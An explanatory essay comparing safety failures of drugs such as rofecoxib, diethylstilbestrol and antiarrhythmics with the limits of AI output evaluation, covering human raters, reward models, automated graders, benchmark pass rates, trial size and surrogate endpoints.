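# When products measured as safe caused harm, and what those cases say about evaluating AI outputs

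## What safety measures measure, and how AI outputs are judged harmful

Regulators and companies usually call a product safe because it did well on a test or a statistic. Some products that did well later injured people or damaged things people depend on. They include several prescription drugs, leaded petrol, and refrigerants that their makers called harmless but that thinned the ozone layer. Social media feeds that rank posts by engagement may be another example, though the evidence is weaker. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now run safety tests on what their systems write, and publish the scores. Whether the earlier failures help us judge these tests depends on what each test measures and how that relates to the harm people care about.

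### Apparent, rated and actual harm

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they take blood pressure tablets, have been feeling sick, and wonder whether to stop taking them. The chatbot tells them, without hedging, to stop today and mention it to their doctor at the next visit.

One man who gets this reply takes propranolol, which slows the heart, and has angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart muscle. FDA's *Inderal® LA (propranolol hydrochloride) Long-Acting Capsules*, the US label for the drug, lists worse angina and, in some cases, heart attacks after patients stop abruptly. Patients should come off it gradually, over at least a few weeks. A woman who gets the same reply takes lisinopril, another blood pressure drug, and learned this morning that she is pregnant. Drugs of that type can injure or kill a fetus, and the 2014 version of the label, FDA's *Zestril® (lisinopril)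 tablets, for oral use*, calls for stopping as soon as possible once a patient knows she is pregnant. For her the reply is right on the main point, though she should not wait for the next visit.

*Actual harm* is damage to people or to what they depend on, whether or not anyone has noticed or recorded it. The man suffers it if he follows the advice and has a heart attack. He suffers none if he ignores the advice, or follows it and is lucky, although he was still at risk. *Apparent harm* is the harm that someone inspecting an output would expect it to cause. Here it is the same in both cases because the words are identical. *Rated harm* is the label or score that a human or automated rater assigns. A rater with a rule against telling patients to stop prescribed drugs will mark both replies as harmful, while one who thinks it common sense to stop a tablet that makes you ill will pass both.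 Neither rater can be right about both people from the text alone, and a longer conversation might not help, since people can have heart disease without knowing it.

*Measured safety* is the test result or statistic that people rely on when they call a product safe, such as "raters found 97% of answers acceptable". A *proxy* is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. Ratings are a proxy for harm, and some proxy is unavoidable because it would be unethical to let patients have heart attacks in order to evaluate a chatbot.

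### How people and machines judge AI outputs

The simplest method is to ask people. A developer pays raters to read outputs and either label each one or choose the better of two. The developer observes a person's response to a text and has to infer what would happen to a user. That inference is better when the rater knows the subject. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, 29 board-certified physicians judged individual clinical actions as beneficial or harmful and produced 12,747 annotations across ten specialties. The benchmark also gives a harm score to doing nothing. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), the worst result among 20 language models and four clinical AI tools was a potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.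 A missing test or referral leaves nothing on the page to object to, so apparent harm is low for the type of error that these physicians most often found to be severe. Their annotations are still expert forecasts, not records of what happened to patients.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers train a *reward model*: a model that learns from ratings to predict which outputs people prefer, and whose scores then serve to train another model. In the usual form it gives each answer a number r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

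P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters choose answer A over answer B in 80% of comparisons, training pushes the gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B), towards ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The developer observes only the raters' choices, and infers from them the scores for a vast number of answers that nobody rated. The scores reflect harm only to the extent that raters considered it and judged it correctly, because the formula has no term for harm.

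An automated grader is a language model that reads an output alongside a scoring guide and returns a grade. From that grade, the developer infers what an expert would have thought of the output, and from that, what would have happened to the user. Even the first inference is unreliable. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares grades from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with clinicians' grades of chats about suicide risk. The most common of the 232 disagreements, at 19.8%, was that GPT-4o's grade was high potential for harm and the clinician's was best practice. Style can also change the grades. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic or wordy phrasing sometimes changed scores by more than the difference between the models being compared. Close agreement with human raters did not rule out this bias, since most sets of human ratings do not control for such phrasing.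 *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports the largest effect from those experiments, in which apologetic language could flip safety preferences by up to 98%. Juries of several graders did better in the same experiments, but a jury cannot correct a mistake that all its members share.

One such shared mistake is not knowing who asked. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied an automated grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Following a guide from *Safe for Whom?* (2025), the grader rated the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of safeguards, then gave an overall score from 1 to 7. The researchers counted 3 or below as high-risk. When the grader was given only the recent turns of a conversation, it rated 20.6% to 26.3% of conversations high-risk,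 depending on the country. For 5,657 of them, the researchers then added what the same person had disclosed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness or a medicine. About a quarter of the conversations that had not been rated high-risk now were, while fewer than a tenth of the high-risk ones lost that rating. Ratings changed most for advice on fitness and lifestyle, which had looked among the safest.

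The answers were the same both times, and only the grader's information differed. The better-informed grades are probably closer to actual harm, since fasting is riskier for someone with an ulcer. *Safe for Whom?* had found a gap in the same direction with invented users, and it was widest for the most vulnerable. But a grader given a list of someone's illnesses may also overestimate the danger, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study can't separate the two effects. They state that they observed risk scores, not health outcomes.

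Some tests count refusals instead of assessing what an answer would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these, AIR 2024, which takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. An automated grader gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for harmful compliance, and the headline figure is the share of responses that score 1. That figure measures how often the model declined, and it takes a further inference to conclude that declining prevented harm. The inference is wrong for the woman on lisinopril, who gets no answer and goes on taking the drug, and it is also wrong if a person who is refused dangerous instructions finds them elsewhere a minute later.

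A *safety benchmark* combines these methods into a fixed set of prompts, a scoring rule and usually one number. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that developers use such numbers in release decisions and marketing, and that policymakers use them too. These uses rely on what Yu and colleagues call a proxy of a proxy, in which the prompts stand in for real use, the grades for harm, and the average for the whole product.

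### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

The same review gives the broadest count of what these benchmarks contain. Yu and colleagues searched preprints and papers from the main machine learning, language processing and AI fairness venues for safety-related keywords together with the word "benchmark". They filtered the results by hand and coded the benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, they found no new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, and they continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark, another checked it, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

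Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, using triggers the designers chose in advance, such as a fixed list of prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new forms of a risk the designers already expected. Five cover problems that researchers had documented in other fields but that safety tests tend to ignore, and two can find risks nobody foresaw. A fixed list is easy to repeat and lets testers ask every model the same questions, but it gives no information about harms that are not on it. Most of the benchmarks (143, or 68%) test a single exchange with the model, so they cannot detect dangers that depend on what the user said earlier.

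As their main or only result, 166 benchmarks (79%) report a proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. The loss is easy to see in a small example. A test has 50 prompts that invite insults and 50 that ask about drug doses. One model fails twice on the insults, the other twice on the doses, and both score 98%. If users send each model a million messages of each kind a month, and the failure rates hold, the first produces 40,000 rude replies and the second 40,000 wrong doses. What one would want to know is closer to

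expected harm = sum over kinds of request of (number of requests × failure rate × average harm per failure)

and a pass rate supplies only the middle term, blended across whatever mix of prompts the designers happened to write. When Yu and colleagues put the first term back, using estimates of how common each kind of request is, systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in the risk they implied.

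The review's percentages are uncertain because it stopped when no new patterns appeared, which is a sound way to catalogue kinds of flaw but a less reliable way to estimate how common each one is. The review also defines safety broadly enough to include fairness, privacy and robustness, counts obscure benchmarks the same as famous ones, and leaves out tests that companies don't publish. Still, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for a true minority to appear as 81%.

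Evidence of actual harm has to come from use, and that evidence is incomplete. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) analysed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a collection of over 1,200 incidents and near misses, and required a direct link between what a system did and the damage. Some of the harm came from systems that worked as intended. For example, Amazon's search ranking is meant to promote popular and relevant products, and an audit found that it placed products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. Testing whether the ranking did its job would not have caught this. A low incident count is also only a proxy for safety, because the database depends on journalism, which favours striking cases, and misses harm that does not occur as separate events, such as the effect on pupils of relying too heavily on AI.

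### What a model learns from "avoid harm"

Developers also use the word "harm" in a model's instructions, such as "be helpful, avoid harm". The model has no independent way to check what is harmful. It has learned from text how people use "harm", "safe" and "toxic", though some of those people were mistaken, and from ratings which of its own answers people call harmful. An error in the ratings can therefore become part of how the model interprets the instruction.

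Not every error has this effect. Take the reply about the blood pressure tablet and set beside it an alternative: keep taking it until a doctor or pharmacist, today, has checked which drug it is. Say that the alternative is the safer reply across all the people who might ask. If each rater picks the wrong one at random a fifth of the time, the alternative still wins 80% of comparisons and the reward model puts it ahead by 1.39. Now say that most raters have never heard of the danger of stopping a heart drug suddenly, and 80% prefer "stop today". The same formula puts the worse reply ahead by 1.39, and ten thousand more ratings from the same people only make that figure more precise. (Raters can also favour harmful answers for reasons other than ignorance, flattery among them.)

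Models learn from more than ratings. If a model's training text included the propranolol label, it has some evidence against the raters, and training on their choices does not necessarily erase it. Developers also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, an AI system uses such principles to identify harmful outputs, which reduces the dependence on raters' habits. Someone still has to decide whether that system applies the principles correctly, often by rating its judgments. The error is hardest to find when the training ratings and the test grades come from the same mistaken guide, because the model learns the mistake and then scores well for repeating it.

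### The test of transfer

None of this establishes that AI evaluation repeats the history of any particular drug or fuel. Here, a historical case *transfers* if the mechanism that caused its gap between measured safety and actual harm is also present in AI evaluation. Showing this requires identifying what caused the gap, looking for evidence that the same cause operates when people and machines rate, score and approve AI outputs, and checking whether anything offsets it. A case may transfer for all AI outputs, for some kinds, or for none.

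A difference between AI and an earlier product matters to the comparison only if it bears on why testers missed the earlier product's harm. Weidinger and colleagues draw lessons for AI from drugs, cars and aircraft, but also list ways generative AI differs from other products: its uses are open-ended, the same input can give different outputs, and people may interact with it socially over long periods. The variation in outputs matters a great deal if testers missed the earlier harm because they tried too few cases, but much less if they were measuring the wrong thing.

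Similarities need the same treatment, as a hypothetical food dye shows. Volunteers ate 1 milligram of it a day for 30 days and stayed well. The test missed the dye's harm because the body never clears it, so it accumulates, and kidney damage begins at 1,000 milligrams. The volunteers had taken in only 30 milligrams when the test ended, but customers who ate the same amount daily reached 1,000 in under three years.

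Two AI products might each pass a 30-day trial and then be used for years. One converts recipes from cups to grams. Like the dye, it had a short test and will have a long use, but nothing carries over from one conversion to the next, so the thousandth is no more dangerous than the first. The trial may have missed a rare error, but that is a different problem, and the remedy is more test cases rather than a longer trial. The other product is a companion chatbot that remembers its users and talks with them every night. If their reliance on it deepens week by week, 30 days may be too short to show the damage. Finding out whether reliance deepens requires studying the chatbot's users, because the dye case is not evidence about them. If it does deepen, the developer can largely offset the risk by following users for three years beside a comparable group without the chatbot, starting before general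 release, and changing the product if the users fare worse.

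## Harm too rare or too slow for the trial to show: drugs after approval

The food dye harmed everyone who ate it for long enough. Most drug side effects affect only some of the people who take the drug, so the number of patients in a trial matters as well as its length. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, and the trials before its approval were too small to show this. But for much of the time Merck sold it, larger trials had already produced evidence of harm.

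### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion p of the people who take it, and n people take it in a trial. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them develops liver failure is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean trial becomes. By convention, statisticians take as the upper bound the value of p at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

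(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of the n people in a trial has an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

For 3,000 patients the bound is 1 in 1,000. A trial group of that size is fairly typical, since companies tend to test a medicine for long-term use on between 1,000 and 4,000 people before approval. Walling (2005), in *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*, estimates that 80 million people took rofecoxib. If a drug with that many users had been tested on 3,000 patients without one case of liver failure, the result would still be compatible with anywhere from zero to 80,000 cases among its users.

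The bound holds only if the researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If doctors in the trial recognise only half the cases of liver failure, the bound doubles to 6/n. A three-month trial, however large, puts no bound on the rate of a harm that begins in the fourth month.

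Regulators accept some of this risk openly. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It states that 300 to 600 patients are usually enough to observe delayed events that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. If an event affects 0.5% of patients, a group of 300 would contain no cases 22% of the time, and a group of 600 about 5% of the time. The guideline also recommends that some patients take the drug for a full year, and suggests 100. If none of those 100 has a particular late side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

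### Signature and background harm

Even when a few cases occur in a trial, they may not show whether the drug caused them. That depends on how common the harm is among people who never took the drug.

From the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer described eight young women in Boston, aged 15 to 22, with a vaginal cancer rarely seen at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug while pregnant with them, compared with none of the 32 mothers in the control group. Before the end of that year, the FDA told doctors to stop prescribing it to pregnant women.

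This was a *signature harm*, one so unusual without the exposure that a few cases point to the cause. Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters. If 6,000 women had taken the drug in a trial and about half had given birth to daughters, we would expect around three cases, enough to stand out against a background of almost none. But a trial that ended at birth would have missed them, however many mothers it included. To find them, the researchers would have had to follow the daughters rather than the patients for some twenty years.

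Heart attacks are a *background harm*. They are common anyway, and a doctor who treats a 65-year-old with arthritis for a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect the painkiller. Only a comparison of rates can show an excess, and the comparison has to be large. To detect a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real, each group needs about

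n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a drug that doubles the risk from 0.5% to 1%, n is about 4,700 per group, or 9,400 people in all. Heart attacks were rarer than this in rofecoxib's arthritis and back pain trials. Walling gives a median of 1.45 per 1,000 patient-years in the groups that did not get the drug. Detecting a doubling of that rate in a one-year trial would take about 16,200 people per group.

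Doctors' reports from ordinary practice are a poor substitute. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends comparing the number of reported cases with the number expected by chance. At the same background rate, 10,000 patients who use a drug for a year should have 14 or 15 heart attacks. If the drug doubles the risk, they will have about 29. But if doctors report only a tenth of these, the manufacturer will hear of three, and the drug will appear to protect against heart attacks. The paper also suggests repeating the calculation with up to ten times the observed cases. This allows for under-reporting, but the answer then depends heavily on a guess about how many cases went unreported.

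### Rofecoxib from approval to withdrawal

Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's defences, and long-term users can develop ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1, so it does less to weaken those defences. But it might also make blood clots more likely, because the body uses COX-2 to make a substance that restrains clotting and COX-1 to make one that promotes it.

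The FDA approved rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. The approval was based on trials that lasted three to six months and enrolled patients at low risk of heart disease, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004).

The next large trial, VIGOR, was meant to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to rofecoxib at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and followed them for a median of nine months (*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, 2000). As Merck had hoped, ulcers, bleeding and similar events were less common on rofecoxib, at 2.1 per 100 patient-years compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, which the paper presented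 as a lower rate with naproxen.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial could not by itself show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them, which had some basis because naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump. But the size of the difference counted against this explanation. The heart attack rate on naproxen was about a fifth of the rate on rofecoxib, so naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference.

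Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) reanalysed VIGOR, counting other cardiovascular events along with heart attacks. The risk on rofecoxib was 2.38 times the risk on naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00). They also compared the heart attack rate on rofecoxib, 0.74% a year, with the rate in the placebo groups of four earlier aspirin trials, 0.52% a year. This comparison is weaker, because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis and may have had a different risk of heart attack from the people in the aspirin trials. Karha and Topol recount that the 2001 paper called for a trial designed to measure cardiovascular risk. Merck did not run one, and FDA did not require it.

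Studies of medical records gave mixed results over the next few years. Karha and Topol list five, with relative risks from 1.0 to 3.15 for various doses and outcomes. The highest risk was for heart attack or sudden cardiac death in people taking more than 25 mg a day. Merck objected each time that such studies were flawed. Studies of this kind do have a general weakness, because doctors choose who gets which drug.

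The evidence that settled the argument over rofecoxib came from APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 1,287 patients took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 took a placebo, for up to three years. A committee that did not know which patients were taking rofecoxib confirmed 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The trial's safety board recommended stopping about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

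These relative risks probably understate how many people were harmed, because trial patients were healthier than the drug's users. Among rofecoxib users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, more than 40% had a history of cardiovascular disease, and heart attacks were eight times as frequent as in the trials' control groups. If rofecoxib multiplied the risk by 2.24 for everyone, a year's treatment would cause one heart attack for every 556 patients like those in the trials, but one for every 70 like those in Tennessee.

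### What the combined trials could have shown by 2001

*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) examined when rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk could first have been seen. It combined 18 randomised trials in patients with arthritis or back pain, adding them one at a time in the order their data became available and recalculating the combined risk after each one.

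Before VIGOR, the trials of rofecoxib had included 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, with no sign that the drug increased the risk. VIGOR added 24 heart attacks. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the combined relative risk was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Later trials barely changed this estimate. Jüni and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

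Their result depends heavily on VIGOR, so the dispute over naproxen affects it too. The relative risk was 2.93 in trials against naproxen and 1.04 in trials against placebo, but the placebo trials had so few heart attacks that anything from 0.34 to 3.12 was plausible. The difference between the two could easily be chance. To test Merck's explanation more directly, they combined 11 observational studies of naproxen. Its users had about 14% fewer heart attacks, with a confidence interval from 1% to 25%. Naproxen may well protect the heart a little, but far less than the 80% that Merck's explanation needed.

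Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen question by combining only placebo-controlled trials, 30 in all, with a total of 20,152 people. According to HCPLive's *Vioxx Adverse Events May Have Been Identified Years Earlier*, they found that the rofecoxib groups already had more clotting events and deaths by December 2000. The relative risk was then 2.18, but its confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 5.81. By June 2001 the relative risk was 1.35, with borderline statistical significance, and by September 2004 it was 1.43 and clearly significant.

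There are reasons for caution about this analysis. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that all the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing Merck, and that Merck called their methods flawed. They counted deaths from any cause and events that the trial doctors reported, whereas Merck's chief executive had told a Senate committee in 2004 that the earlier trials showed no difference in *confirmed* heart events. Retesting the data after every new trial also raises the chance of a false alarm, and the early figure was unstable, falling from 2.18 to 1.35 within six months. But an outsider could not have done this analysis in 2001, because six of the trials, with 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, were unpublished and came to light only through the lawsuits.

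An analyst with all the data in mid-2001 would have had good grounds to call for a strong warning and for the trial that Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol wanted. It is less certain that the evidence already justified withdrawing rofecoxib, because the drug spared some people serious stomach bleeding and the size of its risk was still unclear.

### Did the risk begin only after 18 months?

When Bresalier and colleagues first published APPROVe, they reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. If that were right, the early trials would have missed the harm because it was slow, and reading their results more carefully would not have revealed it. The finding also mattered in court, where Merck was arguing that short-term use had been safe (Prakash 2006, *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction*).

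The claim came from splitting the trial in half:

| Period | Events on rofecoxib | Events on placebo | Rofecoxib, per 100 patient-years | Placebo, per 100 patient-years | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

The relative risk nearly quadrupled after the first 18 months, mostly because the event rate in the placebo group fell by two thirds. The rate on rofecoxib rose by less than a third. The placebo can't have caused that fall, so the low count of six later events in its group may have been partly luck. The confidence interval for the first 18 months includes 1.92, the relative risk for the whole trial, so the results from those months were no evidence that early use was safe.

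Bresalier and colleagues had supported the claim with a statistical test of whether the ratio between the two groups' rates stayed constant over time. The result, P = 0.01, suggested that it had changed. The trial's plan specified a test using the logarithm of time, which gives more weight to the early months, but the analysis had used time itself. *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) quotes the journal's correction of June 2006. The specified test gave P = 0.07, which was not significant, and the journal deleted the statements that the risk had begun after 18 months.

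Some reports erred the other way, overstating the evidence of early harm. HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study* said that the groups had diverged before 18 months, but a P value of 0.07 does not establish that. The journal's statistical consultant was more careful, saying that "one could not conclude from the data" that a shorter course was safe (quoted in NEJM Clinician, 2006).

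Uneven drop-out makes the timing even harder to interpret. In APPROVe, 32% of the rofecoxib group stopped treatment early, against 25% on placebo, and high blood pressure was the side effect that most often led patients to stop. The first analysis excluded events more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain that unequal drop-out can undo the balance that randomisation creates. In APPROVe, the patients most prone to heart trouble may have stopped taking rofecoxib early and then had heart attacks too late for the first analysis to include.

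Later evidence suggests that the added risk began early in treatment. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis of APPROVe, followed most patients for at least a year after treatment ended. It counted a slightly different set of events, 59 in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, and found that the ratio between the groups did not change substantially over time. In Jüni and colleagues' analysis, the relative risk was 2.33 in trials shorter than six months, which was not statistically significant by itself, and 2.17 in longer ones. Karha and Topol saw the VIGOR curves separate within 30 days.

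So the harm's slowness to appear was probably not the main reason for the delay in withdrawing rofecoxib. The drug was on sale for about 64 months. For roughly the first 19, until the end of 2000, too few heart attacks had occurred in the trials to reveal the problem. That period becomes 25 months if it runs until June 2001, when the placebo-controlled trials reached borderline statistical significance. For the remaining 39 to 45 months, the evidence existed but was spread across separate trials, some of them unpublished, and Merck had an innocent explanation for the result of the largest. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a proper cardiovascular trial would also have taken time.

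### Rare failures in AI tests

The rule of three applies to a chatbot as it does to a drug. If a developer runs 10,000 test prompts and finds no dangerous answer, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the chatbot then has 100 million conversations a day, as many as 30,000 could produce a dangerous answer daily without contradicting the test result.

That figure assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound rises to 60,000 conversations a day. If the developer produced the 10,000 prompts by rewording 200 originals, and the model handles all versions of an original alike, the test amounts to only 200 trials and the bound rises to 1.5%, or 1.5 million conversations a day. An overall figure also hides thin coverage of particular subjects. If only 50 of the 10,000 prompts are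 about drug doses, finding no failures is still consistent with a 6% failure rate on doses.

The same problem therefore affects AI testing, but developers have a remedy that Merck lacked. They can run ten million prompts, which lowers the upper bound on failures to 30 a day, whereas a drug trial could not enroll ten million patients. The main burden is then checking the answers. If an automated grader wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred, ten million prompts produce 100,000 false alarms, which someone has to review before the developer can conclude that the test found no failures.

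Adding prompts to a test does not make it more like real use. Rofecoxib's trials could have enrolled ten times as many low-risk patients and still underestimated the harm in Tennessee. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed draw on risks their designers chose in advance, and adding more such prompts measures the same selection more precisely. Replaying real conversations, like those Roy Chowdhury and Garimella graded, addresses this problem better, provided that they include conversations with the people most at risk.

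Harm is also easier to recognise when it rarely has another cause. If a chatbot recommended an industrial chemical in place of table salt, doctors would probably trace a handful of poisonings back to it, because almost nobody eats that chemical otherwise. Depression and loneliness are already common, so individual cases would be hard to trace to a chatbot. Suppose 5% of adults become depressed in a given year and regular chatbot use raises this to 6%. Across 100 million users that is a million extra cases, yet a trial would need about 8,200 people per group, for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Testing more prompts would not reveal it, because the harm occurs in the users and each answer might look harmless.

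### Slow harm and the length of chatbot trials

Observing how a chatbot affects people over a year takes a year, as it does with a drug. Simulated users can complete a year's worth of conversations in an afternoon, but their reactions come from assumptions built into the model about how people change.

In two randomised trials from 2025, people used a chatbot for four weeks. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 adults to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with not using one.

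In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, to 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders and put 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, and the researchers checked again four weeks after the treatment period. This is good evidence of a short-term benefit, but 106 people are very few for detecting rare harm. Even if none of them had suffered a particular serious injury, the upper limit on its rate under the rule of three would still be 2.8%.

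Both trials measured symptoms or feelings on scales, and detecting a change in an average score takes fewer people than detecting a change in the rate of a rare event. With about 327 people in each of its three modes, the trial by Fang and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two modes, about 0.22 standard deviations. A change that builds up slowly is harder to detect in a short trial. Suppose using a companion chatbot raises loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations a week, compared with not using one. After four weeks the gap is 0.04, and a trial would need about 9,800 people per group to detect it. After a year the gap is 0.52, and 58 people per group would be enough.

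A year-long trial with a few hundred people in each group would therefore be more informative about this kind of harm than a four-week trial with thousands, even if the developer replaced the model before the trial ended. Combining several four-week trials, as Jüni and colleagues did with the rofecoxib trials, would add participants but would not make the follow-up any longer.

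## A better reading and a worse outcome: surrogate endpoints

More patients and longer follow-up help reveal a harm only if the trial measures it. Many trials instead measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a proxy that researchers use in place of the outcome itself, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumour size for survival. A surrogate usually changes sooner than the outcome and in more patients, so the trial can be smaller and shorter. But a treatment may improve the surrogate while leaving the outcome unchanged or making it worse.

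### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict test of when a surrogate will do. Let Z be the treatment (drug or placebo), S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to satisfy

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know a patient's reading, learning whether the patient took the drug must not change our estimate of their chance of death. The drug's entire effect on survival has to show up in the reading.

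If the reading has only two values, regular and irregular heartbeat, the criterion gives a simple formula for the drug's effect on deaths:

P(death | drug) − P(death | placebo) = [P(death | irregular) − P(death | regular)] × [P(irregular | drug) − P(irregular | placebo)]

Suppose 10% of people with an irregular heartbeat die within a year, compared with 4% of people with a regular one, and a drug cuts the share of patients with an irregular heartbeat from 50% to 20%. The death rate should then fall by 1.8 percentage points, from 7% to 5.2%. Anyone who expects a drug to save lives because it improves a reading is making roughly this calculation, which is wrong if the criterion fails.

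The criterion is awkward to check because it requires data on deaths among people who took the drug, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the formal criteria match Prentice's underlying definition only when the endpoints are binary.

### Why correlation is not enough

If heart damage causes both extra heartbeats and death, but the extra beats don't themselves cause death, they will predict death but suppressing them will save nobody. If extra beats do cause some deaths, suppressing them should prevent some deaths. But a drug that reduces extra beats may also cause deaths through some other effect that nobody looked for, and counting extra beats gives no information about that effect. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, consider unintended effects of this kind the most important reason why surrogates fail.

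An invented example shows how large the error can be. A patient's risk of dying within a year is 1%, plus 0.2 percentage points for each extra heartbeat per hour, and the extra beats cause the added deaths. Of 1,000 patients who each have 10 extra beats an hour, about 30 will die. A drug cuts the count to 1 in every patient. If it had no other effect, it would lower their risk from 3% to 1.2% and prevent 18 deaths. But the drug also makes the heart more likely to stop if its blood supply falters, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk, so about 62 patients die instead of 30.

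The criterion fails here because 1.2% of people with one extra beat an hour die without the drug and 6.2% die with it. A trial of twenty patients could easily show the fall in extra beats. Detecting the extra deaths would take about 670 patients per group, by the sample-size formula used for rofecoxib. A trial that recorded only heartbeats would miss those deaths however many patients it enrolled.

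### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, damaged muscle can set off early beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. According to Fleming and DeMets, ventricular arrhythmia is associated with a nearly fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these arrhythmias well, and many cardiologists expected them to save lives.

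The FDA approved the drugs for people with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although no trial had shown that they prolonged life. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them. Relief is itself a benefit for patients with severe symptoms, but those with few or no symptoms have little to gain from such a drug except a longer life, so the case for treating them depended almost entirely on the surrogate.

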